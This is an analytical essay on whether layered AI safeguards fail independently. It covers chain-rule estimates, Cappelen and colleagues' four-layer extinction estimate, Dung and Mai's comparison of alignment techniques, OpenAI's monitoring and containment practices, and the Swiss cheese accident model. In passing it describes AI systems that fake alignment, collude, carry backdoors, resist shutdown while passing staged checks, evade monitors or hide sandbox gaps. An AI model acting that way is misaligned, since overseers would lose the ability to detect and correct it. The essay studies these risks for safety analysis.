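When the flaw accounts for most of the risk, the chance that all three strategies fail is roughly the flaw's probability times the cube of its severity, meaning each strategy's failure rate in worlds with the flaw. Halving the probability therefore halves the risk, while halving the severity divides it by about eight. Suppose the developer in the main example halves the chance of the flaw and changes nothing else. Each strategy then fails 6.7% of the time, and all three fail together 1.7% of the time. If the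 developer instead halves the severity, from 70% to 35%, each strategy fails 6.5% of the time, but all three fail together 0.43% of the time. A developer who measured each strategy separately would barely see a difference between the two improvements.

Uncertainty about the flaw's severity also raises the estimate. If the failure rate in a world with the flaw is equally likely to be 40% or 100%, the average is still 70%. But the chance that all three fail rises from 3.4% to 5.3%, mostly because of the worlds where all three are certain to fail.

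A strategy adds much more protection if the flaw doesn't affect it. Suppose reversibility fails 10% of the time whether or not the flaw is present. The reversal term in the chain then falls from 69% to 10%, and the combined risk falls from 3.4% to 0.5%. Even a reversal plan that failed 20% of the time would reduce the combined risk to 1.0%, provided that the flaw did not affect it. Dung and Mai (2025) likewise conclude in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that AI safety research should often favour techniques that fail in different conditions from the rest, even over more reliable ones.

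In the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. With the hidden flaw from the main example, that chance would be about 0.28%, which is about 28 million times the independent figure but 35 times lower than the chance that a single technique fails.

### An estimate with four layers

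Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, have used the chain rule to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity over the next few thousand years. By destruction they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They describe four ways to avoid it and treat them as layers:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
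- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Corrigibility and reversibility would fall mostly under oversight, which needs a way to disable a dangerous system, such as a shutdown button. A ban is like a staged check at which everyone stops.

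The estimate multiplies the chance that a technical plateau fails, the chance that a cultural plateau fails given that the technical plateau failed, the chance that alignment fails given both failures, and the chance that oversight fails given all three. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins in order. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads, and tosses the next coin only if the last one lands tails. The relevant bias of each coin is its bias after all the earlier coins have landed tails.

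The paper works through the calculation for several imagined estimators, without adopting a single set of numbers. The percentages in the middle column are each layer's chance of success if the earlier layers have failed, in the order of the list above.

| Estimator | Chance that each layer succeeds | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
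| "Alignment fan" | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although the pessimist thinks each layer is only nine times as likely to fail. The paper also includes a hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success, and reports a chance of roughly 24% to 81% that every layer fails. The lower end should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

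Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. If someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of preventing extremely powerful AI, there is a 20% chance that such AI emerges. To keep the chance of destruction below 5%, this person must believe that alignment or oversight would then save humanity more than 75% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the strength of the argument depends on how implausible the 75% seems, which the paper argues for by raising objections to each layer in turn.

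Because the probabilities are conditional, the strong optimist's 90% for oversight has to be the chance that it works after research has produced extremely powerful AI, no ban has held and attempts to align the AI have failed. That is harder to defend than a 90% chance that oversight works in general.

Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges to each layer are structurally independent of the challenges to the others, but they acknowledge some overlap between the challenges to alignment and those to oversight. Human fallibility creates weak points in both, and an AI in strategic conflict with humanity is harder to align and harder to control. If so, a failure of alignment is evidence that oversight is more likely to fail too, and the oversight term should be lower than a general opinion of oversight would suggest. The sample numbers don't show how much lower.

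### Overlap between the layers

In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the same paper, Grossi (2025) tries to show how overlap affects the moderate optimist's figure. He accepts the chain rule and starts from complete ignorance, giving each layer a 50% chance. He then notes that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use AI, which works only if that AI is aligned.

He therefore splits oversight into methods that depend on aligned AI and methods that do not, and treats the two as equally likely. If alignment fails, the methods that depend on it are useless, so oversight's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. The chance of destruction becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%. That is 50% higher than 6.25%, although the commentary describes the rise as roughly 33%.

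Grossi similarly argues that banning the research is itself a crude way of controlling dangerous AI, so once the ban has failed, overseers can't use that method either. If methods that depend on alignment, methods that depend on a ban and all other methods are equally likely, only a third of oversight's original 50% chance of success remains after alignment and the ban have both failed. Oversight then fails 83.3% of the time, and the chance of destruction is 10.4%.

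The direction of these changes seems right, but the amounts are not reliable. They depend on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one. Grossi acknowledges that this principle is controversial. The amounts also depend on how finely an analyst divides oversight into kinds. If only one of ten equally likely kinds survived the earlier failures, the result would be 11.9%.

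The assumptions also aren't quite consistent. Grossi assumes that aligned AI always provides oversight, so if alignment has a 50% chance of success, oversight must succeed at least 50% of the time. But he gives oversight only a 50% chance overall, so it would never work when alignment fails. The chance of destruction would then be 12.5%, the same as with no oversight layer.

The 6.25% estimate and the higher ones depend on different interpretations of the 50% for oversight. If the 50% already allows for the failure of alignment, as Cappelen and colleagues intend, then 6.25% stands. If it reflects general ignorance about oversight, the estimator still has to adjust it for that failure. Grossi's commentary is useful mainly for showing how easily someone could put an unadjusted number into the calculation.

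The three correction strategies overlap in a similar way. Reversibility can depend on the AI system's cooperation, for instance if withdrawing the system requires it to report where its copies are running. Suppose reversibility fails half the time when the system resists correction and 10% of the time overall. It must then fail about 5.6% of the time when the system accepts correction. Even if staged scaling were independent of the other two strategies, the chance that all three fail would be 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.5%, which is five times what it would be if all three were independent.

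A failed attempt at one layer can also weaken the next. Grossi imagines an AI accident that leads to a serious attempt at a ban. Research funding dries up, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people's methods for controlling it are out of date. He suggests that something similar happened with nuclear power, where disasters cut investment and so delayed safer reactor designs. He thinks the four-layer model does not really represent this effect. The chain rule can include it, because estimators can condition the oversight term on a failed attempt at a ban, but they will miss the effect if they picture only a world without a ban. For the correction strategies, a failed attempt to retrain a system might teach it what its overseers look for, and so raise the staging term.

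### Layers that nobody has listed

A chain can only include the layers that its author thought of. Grossi shows how much this matters by adding a fifth layer for all the ways of surviving that the paper does not mention. If that layer has a 50% chance of success, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to 3.125%. If it is really four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance of success, the answer is 0.39%. He concludes that we cannot sensibly give the unknown layers a number or even a range, and so perhaps cannot give one for the total either. He adds that unknown layers may interact with each other and with the known ones.

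That last possibility limits how far unknown layers can reduce the estimate. It falls to 0.39% only if each new layer still has a 50% chance of success after everything else has failed. In the hidden-flaw example, adding four more strategies with the same flaw would reduce the chance of total failure from 3.4% to 0.8%. If all seven strategies failed independently, the chance would be one in ten million.

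In another commentary, *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), Dung argues that the method may overestimate the risk because it overlooks some ways of surviving, such as a world with many superhuman AI systems in which the aligned ones hold back the others. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their model gives an upper bound in principle, and are happy to add his scenario as a fifth layer. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend stays away, the reason is probably on the list.

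That comparison is less reassuring for AI than for parties, because people have much more experience of friends missing parties. The reply answers four commentaries, none of them Grossi's, and doesn't discuss overlap between layers. Overlap matters because the result is an upper bound only if the conditional terms are right. If estimators set those terms too favourably because they overlook what can be learned about later layers from earlier failures, the result could be too low even though the list of layers is incomplete.

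### Does one success prevent the disaster?

Like the product rule, the chain gives the chance of disaster only if one success is enough to prevent it. In a third commentary, Vredenburgh questions whether one is enough when harms build up gradually. She compares this to a financial crisis, in which banks slowly become fragile and a shock then brings the system down. Widespread use of AI in politics, the economy and the military could weaken institutions in a similar way, and the danger might remain even if scientific barriers stopped AI from becoming extremely capable. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their definitions cover this case. They would not count it as a technical plateau if weaker AI systems caused extinction over hundreds of years, because those systems were powerful enough to do it.

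That reply preserves the formula by making each layer's standard harder to meet, and the strict definition of success for the three correction strategies does the same. Without such a definition, the effect of dependence varies with how many strategies must work. In the hidden-flaw example, if one working strategy is enough, the chance that protection fails is 3.4%, compared with 0.1% under independence. If two of the three must work, it is 8.1%, compared with 2.8%. If all three must work, it is 18.4%, which is lower than the 27.1% under independence, because failures that happen together affect fewer of the occasions when protection is needed. Analysts therefore need to decide how many strategies must work before correcting for dependence, or they may adjust the estimate in the wrong direction.

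### Where the numbers could come from

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects this kind of estimate, arguing that human extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to estimate its odds from experience. It says the usual comparisons (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths) reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The objection applies even more strongly to the conditional chances, because nobody has a record of what happens after an advanced AI system has defeated both correction and staged checks. People may also judge these chances with a consistent bias.

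The objection is strong against precise figures, and the spread from 0.01% to 65.6% among the imagined estimators supports it. But an analyst can use ranges instead. If the corrigibility term is 10%, the staging term is between 20% and 70%, and the reversal term is between 40% and 90%, then the chance that all three fail is between 0.8% and 6.3%. That range is wide, but even its lower end is eight times the 0.1% that the product rule gives.

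## Do AI safety arguments assume that layers fail independently?

AI developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they rely on several layers of safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. Dung and Mai argue that its value depends on which safety techniques fail in the same conditions, and that, as far as they know, nobody had studied this question before. An author who neglects the question does not necessarily assume that layers fail independently. Authors can make that assumption openly, by multiplying failure rates, or can praise layers in terms that only make sense if their failures overlap very little.

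### Authors who multiply

The people who multiply the layers' failure probabilities are mostly academics, and they tend to attach conditions. Dung and Mai do so to show what defence in depth could achieve. They compare ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time with a single technique that fails 1% of the time. Together, the ten are 100 million times less likely to fail than the single technique if they fail independently, but ten times more likely to fail if they always fail together.

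In the beta-factor model, the ten techniques lose their advantage over the single good one when β reaches 10%, because layers that each fail 10% of the time then all fail together at least 1% of the time, however many there are. The IAEA's generic β is 10%, so an ordinary amount of overlap would be enough to cancel the advantage.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne multiply conditional probabilities, so their arithmetic does not require the layers to be independent. But they come close to claiming independence when they remark that the challenges to each layer are structurally independent, although they allow for some overlap. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, discuss four layers of defence in a section titled "Defence in Depth and the Arithmetic of Independence". One part works through the arithmetic, and the next is called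 "Where the Arithmetic Fails".

### OpenAI's statement of principles

OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles that was online by July 2025, that it borrows from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles by layering its defences so that "all of them would need to fail" before a safety incident could occur. Some layers come from training, which teaches a model core safety values, how to handle conflicting instructions, and how to withstand inputs crafted to make it misbehave. Outside the model, OpenAI adds monitoring after release, intelligence from public sources, and information security.

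OpenAI gives no failure rates and does not discuss whether the layers' failures are linked. It claims that stacking layers reduces the odds of a failure slipping through all of them, which is true of almost any set of layers. In the running example, the claim would hold whether the odds fell from 10% to 9% or from 10% to 0.1%. OpenAI comes closest to addressing dependence when it says that each safeguard has "unique strengths and gaps". If every gap were unique, no two layers would fail on the same demand, which is a stronger claim than independence. Presumably OpenAI means only that the gaps differ to some extent.

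It is also doubtful that all the layers on OpenAI's list would have to fail. If thieves exploited a gap in information security and copied a model, they could run it on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor it, and retrain it to remove its safe behaviour. That single failure would defeat three layers. OpenAI mentions this kind of retraining as a risk when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

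OpenAI says it tests components "individually as well as end-to-end". End-to-end tests can catch joint failures that separate tests miss, as long as the tests reproduce the shared cause.

According to Dung and Mai, Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to technical safety also appeals to defence in depth, explicitly for misuse, where people try to do harm with an AI system. That argument may not carry over to a misaligned system, which could weaken several defences from the inside. Dung and Mai also mention the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as one layer among several.

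The International AI Safety Report 2025, by Bengio and colleagues, concludes that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs", in a passage that Dung and Mai quote. This is a common reason for wanting layers and a good reason not to rely on one method, but it doesn't establish that several unreliable methods would be reliable together.

### Layers that affect one another

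OpenAI's publications from 2026 contain better evidence on dependence between layers, mostly in descriptions of engineering work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access and rebuilt the safety system "around defense in depth". It turned the failures into new tests, used what it learned to improve the model's alignment, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single ones.

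These repairs are sensible, but they draw on the same incident record, which makes the record a coupling factor in reliability terms. A type of failure that did not occur in the incidents could be missing from the new tests, training and monitoring alike. OpenAI also gave users more visibility and control, and that protection seems to depend less on the record being complete.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) covers the changes OpenAI made after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It describes monitoring, alignment and security as "three reinforcing safeguards". If the safeguards reinforce one another, the failure of one may weaken the others.

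Some of the parts are also not redundant. OpenAI's monitoring begins with classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces. The classifiers pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. Likely violations of critical security boundaries then go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A concern that the classifiers miss never reaches the investigators, and the pause rule helps only with alerts that reach staff. Every step therefore has to work, so an extra step adds another way to fail instead of another layer of protection.

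Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models and the models they defend against share a training process, a flaw in that process could affect both.

OpenAI published guidelines for training in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups them under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Several of the recommendations would stop a failure in one area from spreading to another:

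- Automated graders, which score a model's work during training, should not see its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise training could teach the model to evade the monitors that read this reasoning.
- Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. The hidden flaw in the earlier example of three strategies was an ability of this kind.
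- Developers should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, so that agents cannot easily cover their tracks.

In engineering terms, these are measures against coupling factors. They apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, and not to deployment, where reversibility matters most.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that multiple layers "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". Here "dependence" means reliance, and a developer can rely equally on four safeguards that a single cause would defeat. But the paper also says that OpenAI evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. That is much closer to assessing what the chain rule calculates, the probability that all the layers fail together.

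OpenAI measures "monitorability", meaning how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. During training, when alignment is less certain, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. The combined protection therefore depends on how monitorable a model is if its alignment has failed, which could be far lower than the average for well-behaved models.

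OpenAI also tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a demanding test of the sandboxes if the models try their hardest. But a model that wanted to escape later would have a reason to hide any gap it found. If it did, its misalignment would also weaken the test of its containment.

### What a safety case would need to state

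An explicit claim about dependence between layers would naturally belong in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies building the most capable systems should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

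OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This makes it especially hard to show that safeguards fail independently, since two that failed separately in one generation of models may fail together in the next.

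Even excellent evidence that corrigibility, staged scaling and reversibility each fail on 10% of demands would supply only the first term of the chain rule for their combined failure rate. A safety case with a combined figure of 0.1% would also need evidence that the failures are independent. A safety case with a figure between 0.1% and 10% would need estimates of the two conditional terms, which are how often the second strategy fails when the first has failed and how often the third fails when both have failed.

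The criticism that AI safety arguments assume independence is therefore only partly fair. Dung and Mai assume it for an illustration and then drop it, and Cappelen and colleagues come close to asserting it. OpenAI neither asserts nor rejects it in its principles, which don't indicate how much protection the layers lose by overlapping. Dung and Mai have been the most careful about independence in print. OpenAI takes links between layers seriously in some of its recent engineering guidance, but doesn't discuss them as a problem of probability.

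### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai then ask which of seven techniques for aligning AI systems are likely to fail together. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, and RLAIF uses another AI's judgements, based on written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, and developers then train those AIs to match the result.

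Dung and Mai then asked whether each technique is vulnerable to seven conditions, which they call failure modes:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, for instance by accepting a less capable system.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models begin early in their development to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
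- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine the techniques that use some of them to check others.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but extends what it has learned to new situations in dangerous ways.

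In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable to the condition.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
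| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they "share almost all failure modes". Five of the seven conditions threaten all three, so combining them would still leave a developer exposed to those five. Dung and Mai trace this to the common training process, in which a model learns most of its capabilities from a large body of data before alignment training.

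Some experimental evidence suggests that such techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training could all fail to remove a "backdoor", which makes a model misbehave only when its prompt contains a particular trigger.

Adding different techniques helps more. If a developer added representation engineering to the three cheap techniques, only deception and dangerous generalisation would threaten all four. If the developer also added debate, only dangerous generalisation would threaten all five. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering. They are unsure whether developers can fit debate into the usual training process, because debate assumes that a model learns its capabilities and its alignment together. Scientist AI is the only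 technique they consider safe from dangerous generalisation, but they expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

The table's entries are judgements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and uncertain. A "yes" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing in that condition. To calculate a beta factor or a combined failure probability, one would also need to know how likely each condition is and how badly it weakens each technique. In the hidden-flaw example, changing only the flaw's severity could raise the combined failure probability from 0.31% to 10%.

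Counting shared conditions can also mislead because the conditions overlap. Dung and Mai say that RLHF breaks down at very high capability because people can no longer judge the model's work, and they say much the same about what happens when evaluation is hard. Treating these as two conditions partly counts one weakness twice, so a count of five shared conditions may overstate the number of separate causes.

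The text and the table also disagree in places. In the table, iterated amplification is not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but according to the text, its AIs may be prone to both, and a later passage lists only debate and Scientist AI as safe from early deception. This discrepancy appears in both the preprint and the version published in 2026. If the text is right, iterated amplification is vulnerable to four conditions instead of two, and looks less attractive as a source of diversity. The text counts extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table is unclear on this point. Neither disagreement affects the finding about the three cheap techniques.

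Dung and Mai's results apply only partly to the three correction strategies, mainly because they cover training and design but not monitoring, safety evaluations or governance. Dung and Mai regard the omitted approaches as promising additional layers because these differ so much from the techniques in the table. Staged scaling and reversibility fall largely among the omitted approaches. The results bear most directly on corrigibility, which developers would have to instil mainly through training. If the cheap training techniques share most of their weaknesses, using several of them may do little to lower the chance that corrigibility fails.

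At least one of the seven conditions could undermine staging as well as corrigibility. A model that pretends to share its developers' goals might resist correction and also pass the staged checks, which would make staging more likely to fail when corrigibility has failed. Dung and Mai's table doesn't show how much more likely.

Another suggestion is to keep some methods in reserve instead of applying every layer at once. If resistance to shutdown became a recognisable problem, for example, developers could switch to a form of training meant to produce systems that do not resist it. This avoids the drawbacks of using every method from the start, but developers have to notice the problem in time to switch. If a model hid its resistance well enough to pass the staged checks, they might see no reason to switch.

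## Is the Swiss cheese picture a sound model of layered protection?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne based their four-layer estimate on the Swiss cheese model of accidents, which the psychologist James Reason developed between the late 1980s and 2000. Each slice of cheese is a defence, and its holes are that defence's weaknesses. An arrow shows the path of an accident, which happens only if holes in every slice line up to let the arrow through.

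In the running example, holes take up 10% of each of three slices. If the positions of the holes in different slices are unrelated, an arrow aimed at a random spot gets through all three slices 0.1% of the time. If the holes are in the same places in every slice, the arrow gets through 10% of the time. A β of 10% means that a tenth of the holes in each slice lie in the same place in all three. The picture is compatible with any amount of dependence, so what it implies about a set of safeguards depends on where the holes are.

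### How Reason arrived at the picture

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces Reason's path from studying everyday slips to studying industrial disasters. In the early 1970s, while making tea and feeding a cat, he spooned cat food into the teapot. He noticed that the mistake was not random, because the two tasks were similar and he was doing them at once. By 1988 he was comparing accidents to cancer and heart disease, which result from several factors that are each necessary but not sufficient. He called dormant weaknesses in an organisation "resident pathogens". He thought that people in senior positions could create more of them, and that inspectors could find them before an accident, whereas an operator's slip is hard to predict.

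John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew the layers as overlapping planes in 1987, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s. Reason published the best-known version in the British Medical Journal in 2000, simplified for readers who knew little about the study of human error.

Reason attributed the holes to two kinds of cause. Active failures are errors and rule violations by people at the front line, such as an operator who turns the wrong valve. Latent conditions are weaknesses left by earlier decisions, such as poor training or a flawed design, and they may do no harm for years. An accident can happen without any active failure. Andrew Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, gives the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as examples, since both resulted from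 managers' decisions before launch and not from anything the crews did.

### Latent conditions as shared causes

Many latent conditions are what reliability engineers call common causes. For example, a decision to cut maintenance can weaken every defence that needs it. Reason's 1993 version of the drawing has a separate path from managers' decisions to the defences, bypassing the workers. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, argued that culture is uniquely suited to creating and sustaining aligned gaps in the defences because it is pervasive, which makes it a coupling factor in reliability terms.

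Some latent conditions affect only one layer. A badly lit dial, for instance, misleads only the people who read it. Latent conditions that affect several layers usually weaken them without making them fail completely, so they are more like the hidden flaw in the earlier example than the all-or-nothing cause in the beta-factor model.

The reading in which the holes are independent came later. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes holes that "open and close at random" and cause harm when they happen to align. Reason had given this reading some support in a 1990 paper that attributed several disasters to a conjunction of "diverse causal sequences", each necessary and none sufficient, which sounds like a coincidence. But he added that many of the root causes had been present long before the accidents began. Hopkins argues more directly that major accidents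 happen because defences that were supposed to be in place were not, possibly for a small number of organisational reasons, rather than because of extremely improbable events.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers, with some randomness in whether the holes line up. In the same passage, which Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she calls it another version of the domino model, which H. W. Heinrich proposed in the 1930s. Heinrich compared the causes of an injury to a row of dominoes in which the fall of the first brings down the rest.

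As claims about probability, these objections contradict each other. When one domino falls, the next is certain to fall, but when one independent barrier fails, the next is no more likely to fail than usual. Leveson may mean only that the domino and Swiss cheese models both describe an accident as a single sequence of events, which is a fair description of the arrow through the holes in the cheese. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also groups the two as "chain-of-event" models.

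In reply, Hopkins points out that Reason expects the second barrier to hold, in most cases, when the first fails. He acknowledges in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, and that the failure of one sometimes causes the rest to fail, but says this is not the model's fault. That defence works for Reason's books but less well for the 2000 drawing, which does not distinguish active failures from latent conditions, although the accompanying article does. A reader who knew only the drawing would see separate slices with nothing connecting them.

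The same omission would matter for the correction strategies. Drawing corrigibility, staged scaling and reversibility as three slices leaves out the tests that all three may depend on. A beta factor or a conditional term can include that shared cause of failure in the calculation.

### Criticisms that arithmetic can answer

Some critics accept that the model describes whole organisations but find it too vague to use. Shappell and Wiegmann pointed out that it gives investigators no guidance on matching slices and holes to features of a real workplace. Others objected that the drawing does not show how organisational, local and individual causes are connected. It also gives no way to calculate the chance of an accident, because it does not represent how often a layer fails or how much more often it fails after another has failed. For the correction strategies, the chain rule provides that calculation.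 An analyst still has to find the three numbers the rule needs, but can keep the picture as a reminder of what they are for.

Another complaint is that the picture is static. Safeguard's *pure reason*, an article on Reason's work, argues that the picture cannot show safety gradually eroding, although Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the layers. *Hot cheese* offers a variant meant to be more realistic. Grossi thinks the problem is worse for AI, where the technology itself keeps changing.

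Moving holes do not change the average risk if they move independently. If each strategy is open to failure 10% of the time and the three vary independently, all three are open together 0.1% of the time. The risk rises when they vary together. Suppose a developer under growing commercial pressure applies all three strategies a little less carefully each month, and each one's failure probability climbs steadily from 0 to 20%. Each still averages 10%, but over the whole period the staging term in the chain is 13%, the reversal term is 15%, and all three strategies fail together on 0.2% of demands, twice the figure from the product rule. By the end of the period, they fail together on 0.8% of demands.

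Conditional terms can therefore account for drift if the data cover the whole period, but estimates from the early months alone would be far too low. Reason warned in 1990 that elaborate defences in depth make a system opaque. This opacity could let such a decline go unnoticed, because the remaining layers stop most of the accidents that would have revealed it.

Conditional terms also cover holes that interact, as when a failed attempt at retraining teaches an AI system what its overseers look for.

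### When every strategy works and the combination fails

The critics' other main objection is about accidents in which no part fails. In 2004, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel divided accident models into three groups. Simple linear models describe a sequence of events, complex linear models describe latent conditions that combine with risky acts, and systemic models describe causes and effects that act on one another. He put Reason's model in the complex linear group, and *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* uses the same label. Hollnagel's alternative compares accidents to resonance, in which ordinary variations in several activities reinforce one another.

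Sidney Dekker, another critic, argues that people who assume a system consists of independent parts will try to perfect each part and neglect the whole. Leveson treats accidents as failures of control over a whole system. On these views, an accident can arise from the way parts interact even when no slice has a hole.

An invented example shows how this could happen to the three correction strategies. An AI system sets drug doses in one hospital, where pharmacists check every dose. Its developer has written a specification for each strategy:

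- Corrigibility: the system must accept any correction from its developer.
- Staged scaling: the developer may extend the system to more hospitals only after the current version passes tests designed for the larger setting.
- Reversibility: staff must be able to withdraw the running version and restore the last archived one within ten minutes.

The pharmacists notice that the system gives patients with kidney disease too much of one drug. The developer corrects the error, and the system accepts the correction. The corrected version passes its tests, so the developer extends it to 200 hospitals and ends the pharmacists' checks. A month later, staff withdraw that version because of a billing fault, and the last archived version is running within ten minutes. But the archived version predates the correction. It now sets doses in 200 hospitals with nobody checking them, and patients die before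 anyone works out why.

Every strategy met its specification. Engineers who tested each one on 1,000 demands of its own kind might have found no failures, and then no correlation figure would help. If p is zero, the shared part of the beta-factor formula, βp, is zero for any β, and the phi correlation is undefined because its formula divides by p(1 − p).

The chain rule still holds under the strict definition of success, where all three strategies count as failed because none of them averted the overdoses. But its probabilities must then be estimated from trials of the three strategies together, including trials where a withdrawal follows both a correction and an expansion. Testing each strategy against its own specification would make the chance of this disaster look like zero.

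The example also shows that an extra layer can increase the risk, contrary to the assumption in every calculation so far. Here the withdrawal caused the accident. If the staff had been unable to restore an old version, the billing fault would have been the only problem. An analyst therefore has to count the disasters that the strategies cause as well as those they fail to stop.

Suppose interactions of this kind cause 5 disasters for every 1,000 demands, while the strategies' own failures are independent and cause 1. The total is 6, close to the 5.9 that a β of 5% gives with no such interactions. Nobody could tell the two situations apart by counting disasters, but they need different remedies. Making the strategies less alike would reduce β without preventing the overdoses. A rule that staff archive a new copy after every correction would prevent them.

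Someone defending Reason's model could draw a hole in the reversibility slice and label it "archive out of date". Hopkins would probably accept this, since he thinks the model is for finding "but-for" causes, the failures without which the accident would not have happened. He recommends concentrating on the ones that somebody could have controlled, which is a good way to prevent a repeat. But an investigator can draw such a hole after any accident, and the hard part for the correction strategies is finding it before the first one.

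### Reason's reassessment and the model's defenders

Reason questioned how people used his work before most of his critics did. In 1997 he wrote that the search for causes remote from an accident in time and place might have gone too far. In 2006 he revisited the model with Hollnagel and Jean Pariès in a report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. He conceded that the model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", because no decisive experiment could lead anyone to reject it, and said that he had never intended it as a scientific model in that sense. Two years later he still considered it systemic. He thought the truth about accidents was mostly unknowable and less important than practical usefulness.

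Larouzee and Le Coze largely side with Reason. They argue that the critics attacked only the 2000 drawing and ignored the 1990s versions, one of which includes feedback between the levels of an organisation. They credit the model with moving attention from the individual worker to senior decision-makers, and with giving people of different backgrounds a picture they can discuss together. They also suggest that some critics wanted to build academic reputations or sell rival methods, though they note that Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting company themselves.

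The critics' motives don't affect whether safeguards share causes. The historical argument is better, because anyone who applied the 1990s versions of the Swiss cheese model to the three correction strategies would have to ask which decisions lie behind all of them. But even those versions would not have led anyone to the out-of-date archive.

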